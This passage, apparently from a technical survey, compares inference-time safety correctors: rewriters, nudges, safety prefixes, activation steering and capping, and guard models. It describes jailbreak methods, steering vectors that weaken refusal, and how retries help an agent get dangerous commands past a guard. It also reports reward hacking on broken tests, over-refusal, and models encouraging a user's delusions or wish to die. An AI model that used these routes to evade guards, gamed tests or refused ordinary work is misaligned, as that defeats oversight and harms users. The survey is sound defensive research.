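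Suppose the base model recommends a dangerous mixture of cleaning products and a rewriter receives that answer. The rewriter can replace the mixture with baking soda and vinegar, even if the base model never mentioned them. If the answer describes three experiments and only one is dangerous, the rewriter can delete that one and keep the others. But it must have learned that the mixture is dangerous. A small rewriter that hasn't learned this will copy the answer, and one that has learned incorrect chemistry could add a dangerous step to a good answer.

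A chooser needs several answers. If one of them suggests baking soda, the chooser can return it word for word, without introducing errors. It can only accept or reject whole answers, so it cannot remove one bad experiment from an otherwise good answer. It also depends on the base model to produce a good answer. If each draw has a 10% chance of being good, ten draws will include at least one good answer about 65% of the time. If the chance is 1%, that falls to about 10%.

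A chooser that has to return one of the candidates cannot give a good answer when all of them are bad, even if its scores are perfect. Adding a fixed refusal to the list solves the safety problem if the scorer recognises the danger, but the user still has no experiment to try. A corrector that chooses token by token has a better chance, because a bad answer and a good one may begin with the same words. After "You can mix", for example, it could choose "baking" and reach a different answer, but only if the base model includes "baking" among its proposed next words.

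Only the rewriter can supply a good answer that the base model would not have written, which is a strong argument for rewriting when the base model is poor and the corrector knows the subject well. It is more common to pair a capable base model with a small corrector, and in that case a chooser whose list includes a refusal seems safer.

### A single nudge

A corrector can also change what the base model reads and leave the writing to it. *SAFENUDGE* (Fonseca, Bell and Stoyanovich, 2025) runs a detector while the base model writes. If the estimated probability of harm passes a threshold, set at 0.5, the software inserts a passage that the user never sees into the unfinished answer. The passage reads as if the model had just noticed that its answer was unsafe and decided to make it safe, and the base model continues from there. The software does this at most once per answer. The model can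 still write something useful after the insertion, whereas a classifier that only blocks would end the answer at that point.

Fonseca and colleagues imitated a successful attack by giving 260 harmful requests to Llama 3.1 8B and forcing each answer to begin with an agreeable phrase such as "Sure, here is". They repeated the test with an uncensored version of the model. They also measured how well the models performed 260 harmless tasks from IFEval, an instruction-following test. The detector was either a small classifier that reads the base model's activations or the guard model WildGuard. For comparison, they had the model check its finished answer and replace it with a refusal if it classified the answer as unsafe.

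| Safeguard | Standard model: unsafe answers | Standard model: IFEval score | Uncensored model: unsafe answers | Uncensored model: IFEval score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.8% | 60.8% | 98.5% | 60.0% |
| Nudge, small classifier | 45.0% | 55.0% | 93.5% | 56.9% |
| Nudge, WildGuard | 41.5% | 55.8% | 93.5% | 61.2% |
| Check of the finished answer | 21.5% | 48.5% | 35.0% | 45.8% |

WildGuard also judged which answers were unsafe, so the results could favour the version that uses it as the detector. When Llama Guard judged them instead, the nudge still cut unsafe answers by about half on the standard model.

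The same nudge that prevented nearly half of the standard model's unsafe answers prevented only about one in twenty of the uncensored model's. A nudge doesn't contain a safe answer, so it works only if the base model tends to write one when reminded. On the uncensored model, checking the finished answer worked far better than the nudge because a refusal replaces the answer outright. It also reduced usefulness about twice as much as the nudge did on the standard model.

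### A learned prefix

In *Patching LLMs Like Software*, Arif, Murugesan and colleagues (2025) put the same correction in front of every prompt. Their corrector is a prefix of 50 vectors, which the model processes like tokens although they need not correspond to any words. Llama 2 7B represents each token with 4,096 numbers, so the prefix has 204,800 parameters, about 0.003% of the model's total. A company could send it to customers as a small file, like a software patch.

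Training the prefix requires a second model that is safer than the base model. The prefix first learns to make the base model imitate the safer model's answers. It then trains on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one from each model, so that the base model comes to prefer the safer model's answer. Arif and colleagues keep only pairs in which the preferred answer is safe and clearly safer than the other.

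On Llama 2 7B, the prefix reduced a measure of toxicity by 69%. A low-rank adapter with about 200 times as many parameters reduced it by 73% but slowed the model by 24%, while the prefix slowed it by 2.5%. Scores on MMLU changed only slightly. In a separate test on 320 harmful requests, models with a prefix complied about as rarely as the safer models they had learned from.

Nothing limits how far the prefix can change the output, since every token the base model writes can depend on those 50 vectors. A prefix trained to reduce gender bias rather than toxicity still lowered the rate of toxic output on a set of difficult prompts from 100% to zero. The text had become much worse, so Arif and colleagues do not count this as an improvement in safety, though it would look like one from the toxicity score alone.

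Combining prefixes caused a different problem. The prefix trained against toxicity lowered the toxic rate on those prompts to 43%, but averaging its numbers with those of the bias prefix brought the rate back to 100%. Placing one prefix after the other gave a rate of 83%. The best method was to keep training a single prefix, mixing examples of the first problem into the training for the second. That reduced bias sharply and left the toxic rate at 58%. A company that sends out safety patches one at a time would therefore have to test each new combination, even if every patch had worked well alone.

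## Steering a model's internal activations within a limit

A learned prefix changes the model's internal activations by changing what the model reads. Steering instead adds a steering vector $v$, scaled by a strength $\alpha$, directly to the activations $h$: $h \leftarrow h + \alpha v$. The vector is usually the difference between the average activations on two sets of examples, one that shows a trait and one that does not. For Llama 2 7B, the steering vector contains a fiftieth as many numbers as the 50-vector prefix.

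Capping α puts an exact limit on the size of the correction, but the same correction changes the direction of some activations more than others. If $h$ has length 10 and is at right angles to $v$, adding a vector of length 5 along $v$ raises the cosine between the activation and $v$ from 0 to 0.45. If $h$ has length 50, the cosine rises only to 0.10.

In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours at strengths from 1 to 20. For most behaviours, the trait peaked at a low or moderate strength and then faded, while the answers became less coherent and relevant as strength increased. Relevance averaged 44 out of 100 across all trials, compared with about 80 when a prompt asked for the same behaviour. Undesirable traits were among the easiest to induce. Steering raised the hallucination score, for example, by over 60 points more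 than prompting did.

Bas and Novak also found almost no correlation (−0.045) between the gap separating the two sets of examples and how well a vector works. A designer therefore cannot determine a suitable strength from the vector without testing. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) treats choosing and validating the range of suitable strengths as a separate research problem.

### Keeping the norm fixed

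Adding a vector changes both the direction of an activation and its length, or norm. Some methods restore the original norm afterwards:

$$h \leftarrow \|h\|\,\frac{h + \alpha v}{\|h + \alpha v\|}.$$

Others rotate the activation towards $v$ until the cosine between them reaches a target γ. If $v$ has length 1 and $w$ is the unit vector for the part of $h$ at right angles to $v$, the result is

$$h \leftarrow \|h\|\left(\gamma v + \sqrt{1-\gamma^2}\,w\right).$$

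Keeping an activation's norm fixed still allows any change of direction, so it is not a strict limit. Rotating an activation of length 10 by an angle θ moves it by $20\sin(\theta/2)$, which is about 14 for a right angle and 20 for a complete reversal.

An activation's direction also carries most of the relevant information. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, trained simple classifiers to detect truthfulness, sentiment or toxicity from the activations of seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Classifiers given only the direction did about as well as those given the whole activation, while those given only the norm did little better than chance. A rule that fixes the norm therefore still lets the corrector change nearly everything these classifiers could detect.

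The norm, or length, of the activations still affects fluency. Aparin and Gaintseva rotated activations to a cosine of 0.7 and then varied only their length. Making them 20% longer lowered perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, by a factor of about 1.8. Scores for the intended trait changed by no more than about 2.5 percentage points across the lengths they tried.

Rotating an activation strongly toward $v$ at a fixed length may weaken the other information it carries, so strictly preserving the norm can do more damage than letting it grow a little. If an activation starts at right angles to $v$ and rotates to a cosine of 0.7, the part perpendicular to $v$ shrinks to $\sqrt{1-0.7^2}$, or 71%, of its former length. Stretching the whole vector by 20% brings that back to 86%.

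Shifts of the same size can also cost different amounts depending on their direction. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, score a change from $h$ to $x$ as

$$(x-h)^\top \Sigma\,(x-h),$$

where Σ is the average of $hh^\top$ over activations from ordinary text. This makes it expensive to disturb directions that the model uses heavily. If Σ has the value 9 along one axis and 1 along another, a shift of 0.1 costs 0.09 along the first and 0.01 along the second. Their method fixes the norm and the cosine with the target direction, and then finds the cheapest activation that satisfies both.

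The score predicted accuracy losses well in tests of Qwen2.5-14B on six benchmarks, with correlations between score and accuracy stronger than −0.9. At the same rate of steering success, the method kept accuracy up to 20% higher than plain addition did. However, Nguyen and colleagues measured success by how often steering overcame the model's refusals. A corrector can therefore weaken safety while leaving benchmark scores largely intact, so good benchmark scores are poor evidence that a steering vector is safe.

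### A trust region around the current activation

In optimization, a trust region is a neighbourhood within which a step is considered safe. D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026), in *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*, use one to make models that take images and video as input refuse unsafe content. They average the model's activations separately over text prompts it accepts and text prompts it refuses, and use the difference between the two averages as a *refusal direction*. Each step can be no longer than the distance from the current activation to the nearer average.

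The method, called MARS, has three steps:

1. It subtracts the average activation on randomly coloured images. Images of any kind tend to push activations towards refusal, and this removes the common part.
2. It measures the component of the result along the refusal direction. If that is negative, the software does nothing.
3. If the component is positive, the software moves the activation in the refusal direction by the distance to the nearer average.

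Step 2 is a one-sided limit, since the corrector can only push towards refusal. Step 3 is less cautious than its name suggests. The formulas multiply the positive component by a strength inversely proportional to it, so the component's size cancels out. An activation that barely leans towards refusal therefore gets as long a step as one that leans strongly, if both are equally far from the nearer average. The permitted step also grows as the activation moves away from both averages, where the designers have the least data about what a step will do.

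The table gives results for five models. The images come from a set of safe and unsafe pictures that the models captioned, and the exam is MMMU, a set of questions about images from many academic subjects.

| Model | Unsafe images refused, before | Unsafe images refused, after | Safe images refused, after | Exam accuracy, before | Exam accuracy, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 18.2% | 43.3% | 1.3% | 39.8% | 39.8% |
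| Molmo2 8B | 0.2% | 68.1% | 7.3% | 50.1% | 50.1% |
| InternVL 3.5 8B | 11.2% | 70.4% | 10.3% | 51.3% | 51.4% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 14.2% | 78.5% | 2.2% | 50.8% | 50.8% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 22.9% | 51.1% | 0.6% | 50.8% | 38.2% |

Before steering, none of the models refused more than 0.5% of the safe images. After steering, Qwen3.5 still refused almost none of them, but its exam accuracy fell by 12.6 percentage points. D'Incà and colleagues attribute the drop to modest over-refusal. Checking only the safe images would not have revealed the drop, whatever its cause.

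The correction for images mattered more than the gate. Molmo2 refused 99.2% of the safe images without the correction. Removing the gate hardly changed refusal rates and lowered accuracy on a harder version of the exam by 0.5 to 1.9 points in the three models tested.

### Sparing ordinary prompts

A designer can also restrict which activations the corrector responds to. Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaSteer*, replace the fixed vector with a matrix Δ that computes a different correction for each activation:

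$$h \leftarrow h + \lambda \Delta h.$$

The goal is for Δh to be zero for ordinary prompts and equal to the refusal direction $r$ for harmful ones. Let $H_b$ be a matrix whose columns are activations from many ordinary prompts. The first requirement is then $\Delta H_b = 0$, so every row of Δ must be at right angles to all of those activations. The set of vectors with this property is the *null space*.

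To satisfy $\Delta H_b = 0$, the method computes the eigenvectors of $H_b H_b^\top$. If an eigenvalue is zero, ordinary activations have no component along its eigenvector. If $U$ contains the eigenvectors with zero eigenvalues, the matrix $P = UU^\top$ keeps only the part of an activation that lies in those directions. Setting $\Delta = \tilde\Delta P$ therefore gives $\Delta H_b = \tilde\Delta P H_b = 0$ for any $\tilde\Delta$. The method then fits $\tilde\Delta$ by a form of linear regression so that activations from harmful prompts produce a correction as close as possible to $r$.

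In two dimensions, suppose that ordinary activations lie on the horizontal axis and harmful ones have a height of about 2. The matrix can respond only to height. An ordinary activation at (5, 0) gets no correction, a harmful one at (5, 2) gets all of $r$, and an activation halfway between them, at (5, 1), gets half of $r$.

Sheng and colleagues tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters against seven kinds of attack. The task score averages results on harmless questions, general instructions and two sets of mathematics problems.

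| Model | Attacks resisted, no steering | Attacks resisted, fixed refusal vector | Attacks resisted, AlphaSteer | Task score, no steering | Task score, fixed refusal vector | Task score, AlphaSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.0% | 100% | 91.9% | 67.1 | 29.1 | 67.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 20.6% | 100% | 97.3% | 77.6 | 19.7 | 75.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 24.7% | 99.4% | 98.2% | 63.8 | 2.4 | 62.4 |

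With the fixed vector, the models resisted nearly every attack but became almost useless. AlphaSteer protected them slightly less but preserved nearly all of their usefulness. It also compared well with a gate that adds the refusal vector only when an activation looks harmful. With that gate, all three models scored zero on both sets of math problems, probably because the gate misclassified the problems as harmful requests.

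The null-space constraint is only approximate in practice. Few directions have an eigenvalue of exactly zero, so Sheng and colleagues treat a chosen percentage of the smallest eigenvalues as zero, and ordinary prompts get a small correction instead of none. The guarantee also covers only activations like those in the sample, so an unusual but harmless prompt could still set off a refusal.

The limit can also stop the corrector from acting on a harmful prompt. If the prompt produces an activation $H_b c$, a weighted sum of ordinary activations, then $\Delta H_b c = 0$ and the corrector does nothing, however dangerous the request is. This could help explain why AlphaSteer resisted only 63% of one kind of attack on Llama, while the fixed vector resisted all of it, although the experiment does not test that explanation.

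The constraint also doesn't limit the size of a correction. In the two-dimensional example, an activation at height 20 would get a correction of ten times $r$. And as Sheng and colleagues acknowledge, someone could train the matrix to produce $-r$ instead. The constraint would then preserve performance on ordinary prompts while the corrector weakened refusal on harmful ones, so ordinary benchmarks would show little sign of the problem.

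### Adding and capping in two dimensions

A cap looks at one component of the activation and acts only when that component crosses a threshold. Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, write the two versions next to addition. Let $v$ have length 1, let $p = v^\top h$ be the component of $h$ along it, and let τ be the threshold:

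- Addition: $h \leftarrow h + s v$, so the component becomes $p + s$.
- Cap: $h \leftarrow h - \max(0, p-\tau)\,v$, so the component becomes the smaller of $p$ and τ.
- Floor: $h \leftarrow h + \max(0, \tau-p)\,v$, so the component becomes the larger of $p$ and τ.

People often call both threshold rules "capping". Another method, which *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) calls clamping, sets the component to the same constant for every activation.

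Suppose $v = (1, 0)$ and the model behaves well when the first coordinate is at least 2. The table compares adding 1.5, clamping to 2 and applying a floor of 2.

| Original activation | Add 1.5 | Clamp to 2 | Floor of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | (4.5, 1) | (2, 1) | (3, 1) |
| (0.5, 1) | (2, 1) | (2, 1) | (2, 1) |
| (−1, 2) | (0.5, 2) | (2, 2) | (2, 2) |

In the first row, the activation needs no correction. Addition still pushes it further out, which may harm fluency, while clamping pulls it back and the floor leaves it unchanged. In the second row, all three methods give the same result. In the third, addition moves the activation too little, while the floor moves it by 3, twice as far as addition ever would.

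Addition limits how far the activation moves but doesn't control where it ends up. A floor guarantees a minimum value for the first coordinate, however large a move that requires. If that coordinate were −100, the floor would move the activation by 102. A designer who also wants to limit the move has to cap the size of the correction, and the most extreme activations will then stay below the floor. None of the three rules changes the second coordinate, so they cannot fix a problem in it.

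### Activation capping on the Assistant Axis

*The Assistant Axis*, from January 2026, is the best-known test of capping. The researchers had three models answer 240 questions in each of 275 roles, such as consultant and ghost, and also as their normal Assistant persona. They averaged the activations for each role. The axis runs from the average over all roles to the average for the Assistant persona.

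Models can move along this axis without being told to. In simulated conversations, they stayed near the Assistant end during coding and writing tasks but drifted away when users described emotional problems or pressed them about their own nature. In a separate test on Qwen 3 32B, first responses further from the Assistant end were more often followed by a harmful second response, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.52.

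The correction at each layer is

$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min(\langle h, v\rangle - \tau,\ 0),$$

where $v$ is the axis, $\langle h, v\rangle$ is the activation's component along it and τ is the threshold. If the component is 0.5 and τ is 2, the minimum is −1.5, so the formula adds $1.5v$. If the component is 3, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. Meek and colleagues would call this a floor.

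To set τ, the researchers computed the components for 912,000 responses, some in the Assistant persona and some in other roles. They tried the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles as thresholds, and the 25th gave the best balance between safety and ability. That threshold is close to the average for the Assistant persona, so the correction probably also nudges many ordinary responses.

Correcting a single layer was not enough. The best results came from correcting layers 46 to 53 of the 64 in Qwen 3 32B, and layers 56 to 71 of the 80 in Llama 3.3 70B. This reduced harmful responses to 1,100 attack prompts by nearly 60%. Scores did not fall overall on four benchmarks of instruction-following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence, and they rose slightly in some settings.

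The 60% reduction is relative. Without steering, the attacks succeeded 65% to 89% of the time, depending on the model, so a 60% cut still leaves between a quarter and just over a third of the prompts with a harmful answer. These attacks worked by changing the model's persona, which is the problem the cap was built to correct, and other kinds of attack might not move the activation along this axis at all.

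The researchers also chose the layers and the threshold by comparing many settings on these same attacks and benchmarks. The best score among many settings usually overstates how well that setting works somewhat, because chance affects which setting scores best. Choosing the setting on one set of prompts and measuring it on another would give a fairer estimate.

They did check the chosen settings on a few longer conversations. In one, Llama without the cap endorsed a distressed user's wish to die, while with the cap it recognised the distress and suggested contact with other people. In another, Qwen without the cap encouraged a user's delusions about having awakened it, while with the cap it gave measured answers. These examples are useful, but they do not show how a person would have responded to the capped model, because the user's messages were the same in both versions. The models were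 also not among the most capable of their time, and Qwen ran with its reasoning mode off.

*Where is the Mind?* (2026) repeated the conversation about awakening and applied the cap only while Qwen 3 32B was writing. That was enough to keep its answers near the Assistant end of the axis. While the model read the user's messages, its position on the axis hardly depended on which persona had been answering, and the paper suggests that the model uses the axis to represent the user while reading. The original experiments capped every token, including the user's, so part of the correction may have changed how the model represented the user. Capping only the model's tokens seems safer if it works as well.

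Meek and colleagues use a cap to reduce cheating by Qwen3.5-27B on programming tasks whose tests are deliberately broken, so that the model can pass only by cheating. They compared the model's activations in passages where it decided to cheat with those in passages where it declined, and used the difference as a direction. The component along this direction was volatile before the model cheated, so they suspected that short spikes matter more than a steady shift. A cap suits that pattern because it cuts off spikes and leaves the rest of the reasoning alone. They report that the cap substantially reduced cheating without a comparable loss of ability.

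### Why a small vector can still weaken refusal

None of these limits on size takes account of what else the vector changes. Let $\hat r$ be a model's refusal direction, scaled to length 1, and let θ be the angle between it and a steering vector $v$. Adding $\alpha v$ changes the component along $\hat r$ by

$$\alpha\,\|v\|\cos\theta.$$

Adding a vector of length 5 at right angles to $\hat r$ leaves the component along $\hat r$ unchanged, while adding a vector of length 1 directly against $\hat r$ lowers it by 1. The shorter vector is more dangerous, but a rule based only on length would favor it.

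Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) showed in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* that steering vectors can change how often a model complies with harmful requests, even when they weren't designed to affect refusal. They built vectors for traits such as openness, sycophancy and self-awareness, and added them to six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. Under attack, the models' rate of compliance with harmful requests rose by up to 57 percentage points or fell by up to 50, depending on the vector. Without an attack, the change was usually less than 15 points.

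A vector's name predicted its effect poorly. Steering towards sycophancy generally increased harmful compliance, as one might expect, but steering towards coordination with other AI systems reduced it. Its angle to the refusal direction was a much better predictor. In the test where the effect was clearest, the correlation between the cosine of this angle and the change in compliance was between −0.92 and −0.95 for five of the six models. The smallest model showed no such relationship. Vectors that pointed towards refusal could also make a model refuse more harmless requests.

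The obvious repair is to remove the overlap before using the vector:

$$v \leftarrow v - (v^\top \hat r)\,\hat r.$$

The new vector is at right angles to $\hat r$, so it no longer changes the refusal component at the layer where the software adds it. But using it reduced the average change in harmful compliance by only about 15% to 25% in the five larger models, and by 11% in the smallest. Li and colleagues suggest that refusal may depend on several directions, not just $\hat r$, and that later layers may turn the new vector into something that affects refusal again.

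### Removing the harmful part of a steering vector

The August 2026 follow-up by Li and Kasneci, *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, presents a method that learns which direction to remove. They used vectors for three traits (corrigibility, power-seeking and self-awareness) and tested each under seven conditions: harmful requests alone and with each of six kinds of attack. The table gives the average percentage of harmful requests the model complied with.

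| Model | No steering | Original vector | Known refusal direction removed | Learned direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.5 | 35.0 | 33.6 | 15.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 9.0 | 26.8 | 18.8 | 7.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.5 | 12.5 | 10.8 | 2.3 |

Removing the known refusal direction undid less than half of the damage to Qwen2.5-14B and only about a seventh of the damage to the other two models. Removing the learned direction brought both Qwen models below their unsteered rates and Llama to within one percentage point of its own.

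The repair formula is the same as before, with a learned unit vector $\hat b$ in place of $\hat r$:

$$v^* = v - (v^\top \hat b)\,\hat b.$$

The model stays frozen, and training adjusts only $\hat b$. On harmful requests, training compares the steered model with the unsteered one and rewards a high probability for words that typically begin a refusal. It does this under two constraints. On prompts that bring out the trait, the output distribution must stay close, in KL divergence, to the one the original vector produces. On harmless prompts, refusal words must not become more likely than they are without steering. Each constraint has a weight that rises while the constraint is violated and falls while it is met, so the designers do not have to balance the aims by hand.

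Both constraints were necessary, apparently because optimizing only for refusal also increases refusals of harmless requests. In a test with the corrigibility vector on Llama, the full method left false refusals slightly below the unsteered rate. They rose by 13 percentage points without the limit on false refusals, and by 50 without either constraint.

The repaired vectors also kept most of their intended effect, shifting the target trait on average by 105% of the original amount on Qwen2.5-7B, 113% on Llama and 88% on Qwen2.5-14B. Much of the damage to safety therefore came from a part of the vector that was not needed to shift the trait. Learning two directions instead of one lowered harmful compliance a little further in one test, but cut the effect on the trait by more than half.

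In the published results, halving the strength of the original vectors reduced the average rise in harmful compliance across the seven conditions from 10.5 to 5.2 percentage points on Qwen2.5-7B, from 17.8 to 8.2 on Qwen2.5-14B and from 11.0 to 2.0 on Llama. A tighter limit therefore helps, but about half of the increase remained on the Qwen models. The general form of the repair removes the harmful part of the vector and then rescales the vector to its original length, so a safe vector and an unsafe one can have exactly the same norm.

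The evidence for the repair is too narrow to support a guarantee. Li and Kasneci trained it on harmful requests presented alone or with three kinds of attack, and it also worked against three kinds that were absent from training. But it worked less well in some cases than on average. In the worst combination of trait and attack, Llama complied with 8.3% of harmful requests after the repair, compared with 4.7% in its worst unsteered case. The largest model tested had 14 billion parameters, and the earlier study found that sensitivity to the refusal direction grew with model size. Each steering vector also needs its own repair.

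A cap can weaken refusal in the same way that adding a vector can. When the cap is a floor that raises the component along $v$ from $p$ to $\tau$, it adds $(\tau - p)v$ and changes the refusal component by $(\tau-p)\cos\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between $v$ and the refusal direction. If $v$ points partly against refusal, refusal weakens most in the activations that the floor moves furthest. *The Assistant Axis* measured harmful answers directly and found that its cap reduced them. A cap along a direction chosen for another purpose, such as tone or political balance, needs the same measurement before anyone relies on it.

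## Guard models that can only allow, block or redirect

A guard model reads the prompt, the answer or both and returns a verdict. Ordinary software then allows the answer, blocks it or redirects the request. Unlike a steering vector, which can weaken refusal because it changes what the base model computes, a guard model leaves that computation alone. This is about as little authority as a corrector can have and still be useful. But the guard can block harmless content or allow harmful content, and what the software does after a block can extend the guard's influence beyond a single verdict.

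### From text to verdict

A guard that reads only the prompt can stop a request before the base model writes anything, but it has to predict what the answer would contain. Checking the finished answer avoids that prediction but makes the user wait. Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a version that writes a label for a complete text and a streaming version that scores the answer after every token.

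To train the streaming version, the Qwen Team had to find the token at which each unsafe answer became unsafe. They had several language models continue the answer from every token, and looked for the first one after which at least 85% of the continuations were unsafe. A larger model also had to judge the text up to that token unsafe, because language models sometimes continue harmless text with harmful text. In use, the guard raises an alarm only when it classifies two tokens in a row as unsafe. In about 86% of 813 test answers, the first alarm fell in the sentence that human annotators had marked as the first unsafe one, so the user may already have read part of that sentence.

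Some answers look harmless without the prompt. For example, a user can ask the base model to call chemical reagents "food flavorings", which makes the answer look like a recipe. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a guard that reads the answer together with the prompt while the base model is still writing.

Most guards compute a score $z$, turn it into a probability of harm, $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, and block if $p$ reaches a threshold. A score of 2 gives a probability of 0.88, so the guard blocks at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.9. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) uses two thresholds. A lightweight classifier decides the cases that score below the lower threshold or above the upper one, and a larger model decides those in between, so the share in between determines the extra compute. Qwen3Guard has a third label, "controversial",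 which the operator can treat as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode). *OpenGuardrails* (2025), which presents a rival system, objects that this gives the operator two settings instead of a threshold to tune.

After a block, the software can show a refusal, ask the base model to try again, pass the request to a weaker model that could do less damage, or hold it for a person. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a guard for a coding agent that combines some of these responses. The guard checks commands before the agent runs them, but it doesn't check edits inside the project or actions that only read files. If the guard blocks a command, the agent receives the reason and can look for a safer way. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the software stops the agent and asks the user.

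### How far one bit reaches

A guard that always gives the same refusal when it blocks cannot make any harmful answer more likely, and neither can the strictest one-sided limit on token probabilities. But a faulty guard can still refuse everyone, or only certain people or subjects. It can also let every harmful answer through, which is no worse than having no guard unless people have dropped another safeguard because of it. Claude Code's guard, for example, replaces the user's approval of each command, so a dangerous command that it misses runs without anyone having looked at it.

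A guard that can only block answers can still choose which one the user sees, given enough retries. If the base model gives a certain answer 1% of the time and the guard blocks everything else, the user sees that answer 1% of the time with one try, 18% with 20 tries and always with unlimited tries. The correction bound therefore depends on the number of retries, even though each verdict is a single bit.

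Retries also give a dangerous action more chances to get past the guard. Claude Code's guard missed 17% of dangerous commands in one of Anthropic's tests. An agent could try three variants of such a command before the limit of three blocks stopped it. If the guard's errors were independent, the probability that at least one variant got through would be $1 - 0.83^3$, or 43%. Errors on similar commands are probably correlated, which would lower this figure, but an agent that learns from each block could raise it.

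Returning a reason further increases the guard's influence, because the base model reads what the guard writes. Anthropic has a good practical motive for this, since a false alarm then makes the agent retry once instead of ending a long session. But the argument that a guard cannot write content no longer fully applies.

Training on a guard's verdicts can change the base model's behaviour. When the Qwen Team rewarded a small model only for answers that Qwen3Guard labelled safe, the model's refusal rate on a safety test rose from 12.9% to 96.6%. With a reward that also counted helpfulness and penalised refusals, the rate was 5.3%, and a separate guard still judged 98.1% of the answers safe.

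### Thresholds and false alarms

Suppose that 1,000 of a million requests are harmful, and that a guard detects 95% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless ones. It blocks 950 harmful requests and misses 50. It also blocks 4,995 of the 999,000 harmless requests, so only 16% of its blocks are correct.

This happens because harmful requests are rare. If only 100 in a million requests were harmful, about 2% of the same guard's blocks would be correct. In the original example, the false-alarm rate would have to fall below 0.1% for half of the blocks to be correct.

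Making 4,995 wrong refusals to get 950 correct ones is worthwhile if letting a harmful request through does more than about 5.3 times as much harm as refusing a harmless one. This condition seems easy to meet for weapons and hard to meet for mild rudeness, so one threshold for every subject makes little sense.

Claude Code's guard works in two stages to reduce this problem. The first gives a quick yes or no and is told to err towards blocking. The second reasons about the flagged commands before deciding. Anthropic measured the false-alarm rate on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents and the miss rate on 52 real commands that went beyond what the user had authorised. The table applies those rates to a million actions, assuming 1,000 are dangerous.

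| Guard | Dangerous actions blocked | Dangerous actions missed | Harmless actions blocked | Share of blocks that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | 950 | 50 | 4,995 | 16% |
| Claude Code, first stage alone | 934 | 66 | 84,915 | 1% |
| Claude Code, both stages | 830 | 170 | 3,996 | 17% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the false alarms but lets through 104 dangerous actions that the first stage had caught. With only 52 test commands, the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 10% and 30%.

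### What current guards detect and cost

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers guard against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the 2025 version checked prompts and answers separately, refused 0.38% of real traffic and increased computation by 23%. Its successor starts with a linear probe, a weighted sum of the base model's activations. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a second classifier, built on the small language model Claude Haiku 4.5, and the system then combines both scores. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of requests.

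Cunningham and colleagues also paid people to look for ways around four versions of the guard. They counted a weakness as serious if it produced detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions.

| Version | Compute, relative to the first row | Serious weaknesses found | Attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks of prompt and answer | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
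| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The compute figures compare guards with one another, not with the base model. If the guard in the first row used 23% of the base model's compute, as the original did, the newest one would use less than 1%. This saving is better established than the gain in robustness. At the first guard's rate, 198,000 attempts would turn up about 3.7 serious weaknesses on average, but would turn up one or none by chance about 12% of the time.

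Laboratories usually summarise a guard's accuracy as an F1 score, which combines the share of flagged texts that are unsafe with the share of unsafe texts that the guard flags. The score depends heavily on how common unsafe texts are. The guard with 95% detection and 0.5% false alarms would score 97 out of 100 on a test set that is half unsafe, but 27 on the million requests.

The largest Qwen3Guard model, with 8 billion parameters, averaged 90.0 on seven sets of English prompts when the Qwen Team used whichever mode scored better on each set. The best earlier guard averaged 87.0. With one mode throughout, the Qwen3Guard average is 86.2 (strict) or 86.3 (loose), slightly below the earlier guard. The test sets use different standards for what is unsafe. Strict mode scored 91.4 on one set and 68.9 on another, while loose mode scored 76.0 and 82.8 on the same two. An operator who knows which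 standard applies can choose the right mode, but one who serves many kinds of users may not know.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard handles this disagreement differently. The developer supplies a written policy each time, and the guard reasons about whether the text breaks it, so the developer can change the rules by editing the policy instead of retraining the guard (*Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*, 2025). OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) tested the guard on several policies at once and counted an item as correct only if the verdict was right for every policy. The larger model got 46.3% of items right, compared with 43.2% for the general-purpose GPT-5 and 52.2% for a guard that OpenAI uses internally.

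Flexible guard models can be less accurate and use more compute. OpenAI found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality examples can still perform better, and it runs smaller classifiers first to decide what its internal guard should examine. According to Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly*, the company said safety reasoning had used up to 16% of total compute in some recent launches.

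### Unfamiliar prompts and languages

A guard model's accuracy can fall sharply on text unlike its training data. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tested guards on public benchmarks and on newly written prompts. Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest overall accuracy, but its accuracy was 57.2 percentage points lower on the new prompts than on the public ones. The drop for IBM's Granite Guardian was only 6.5 points. Qwen3Guard may have done better on the public prompts because its training data included them or similar ones.

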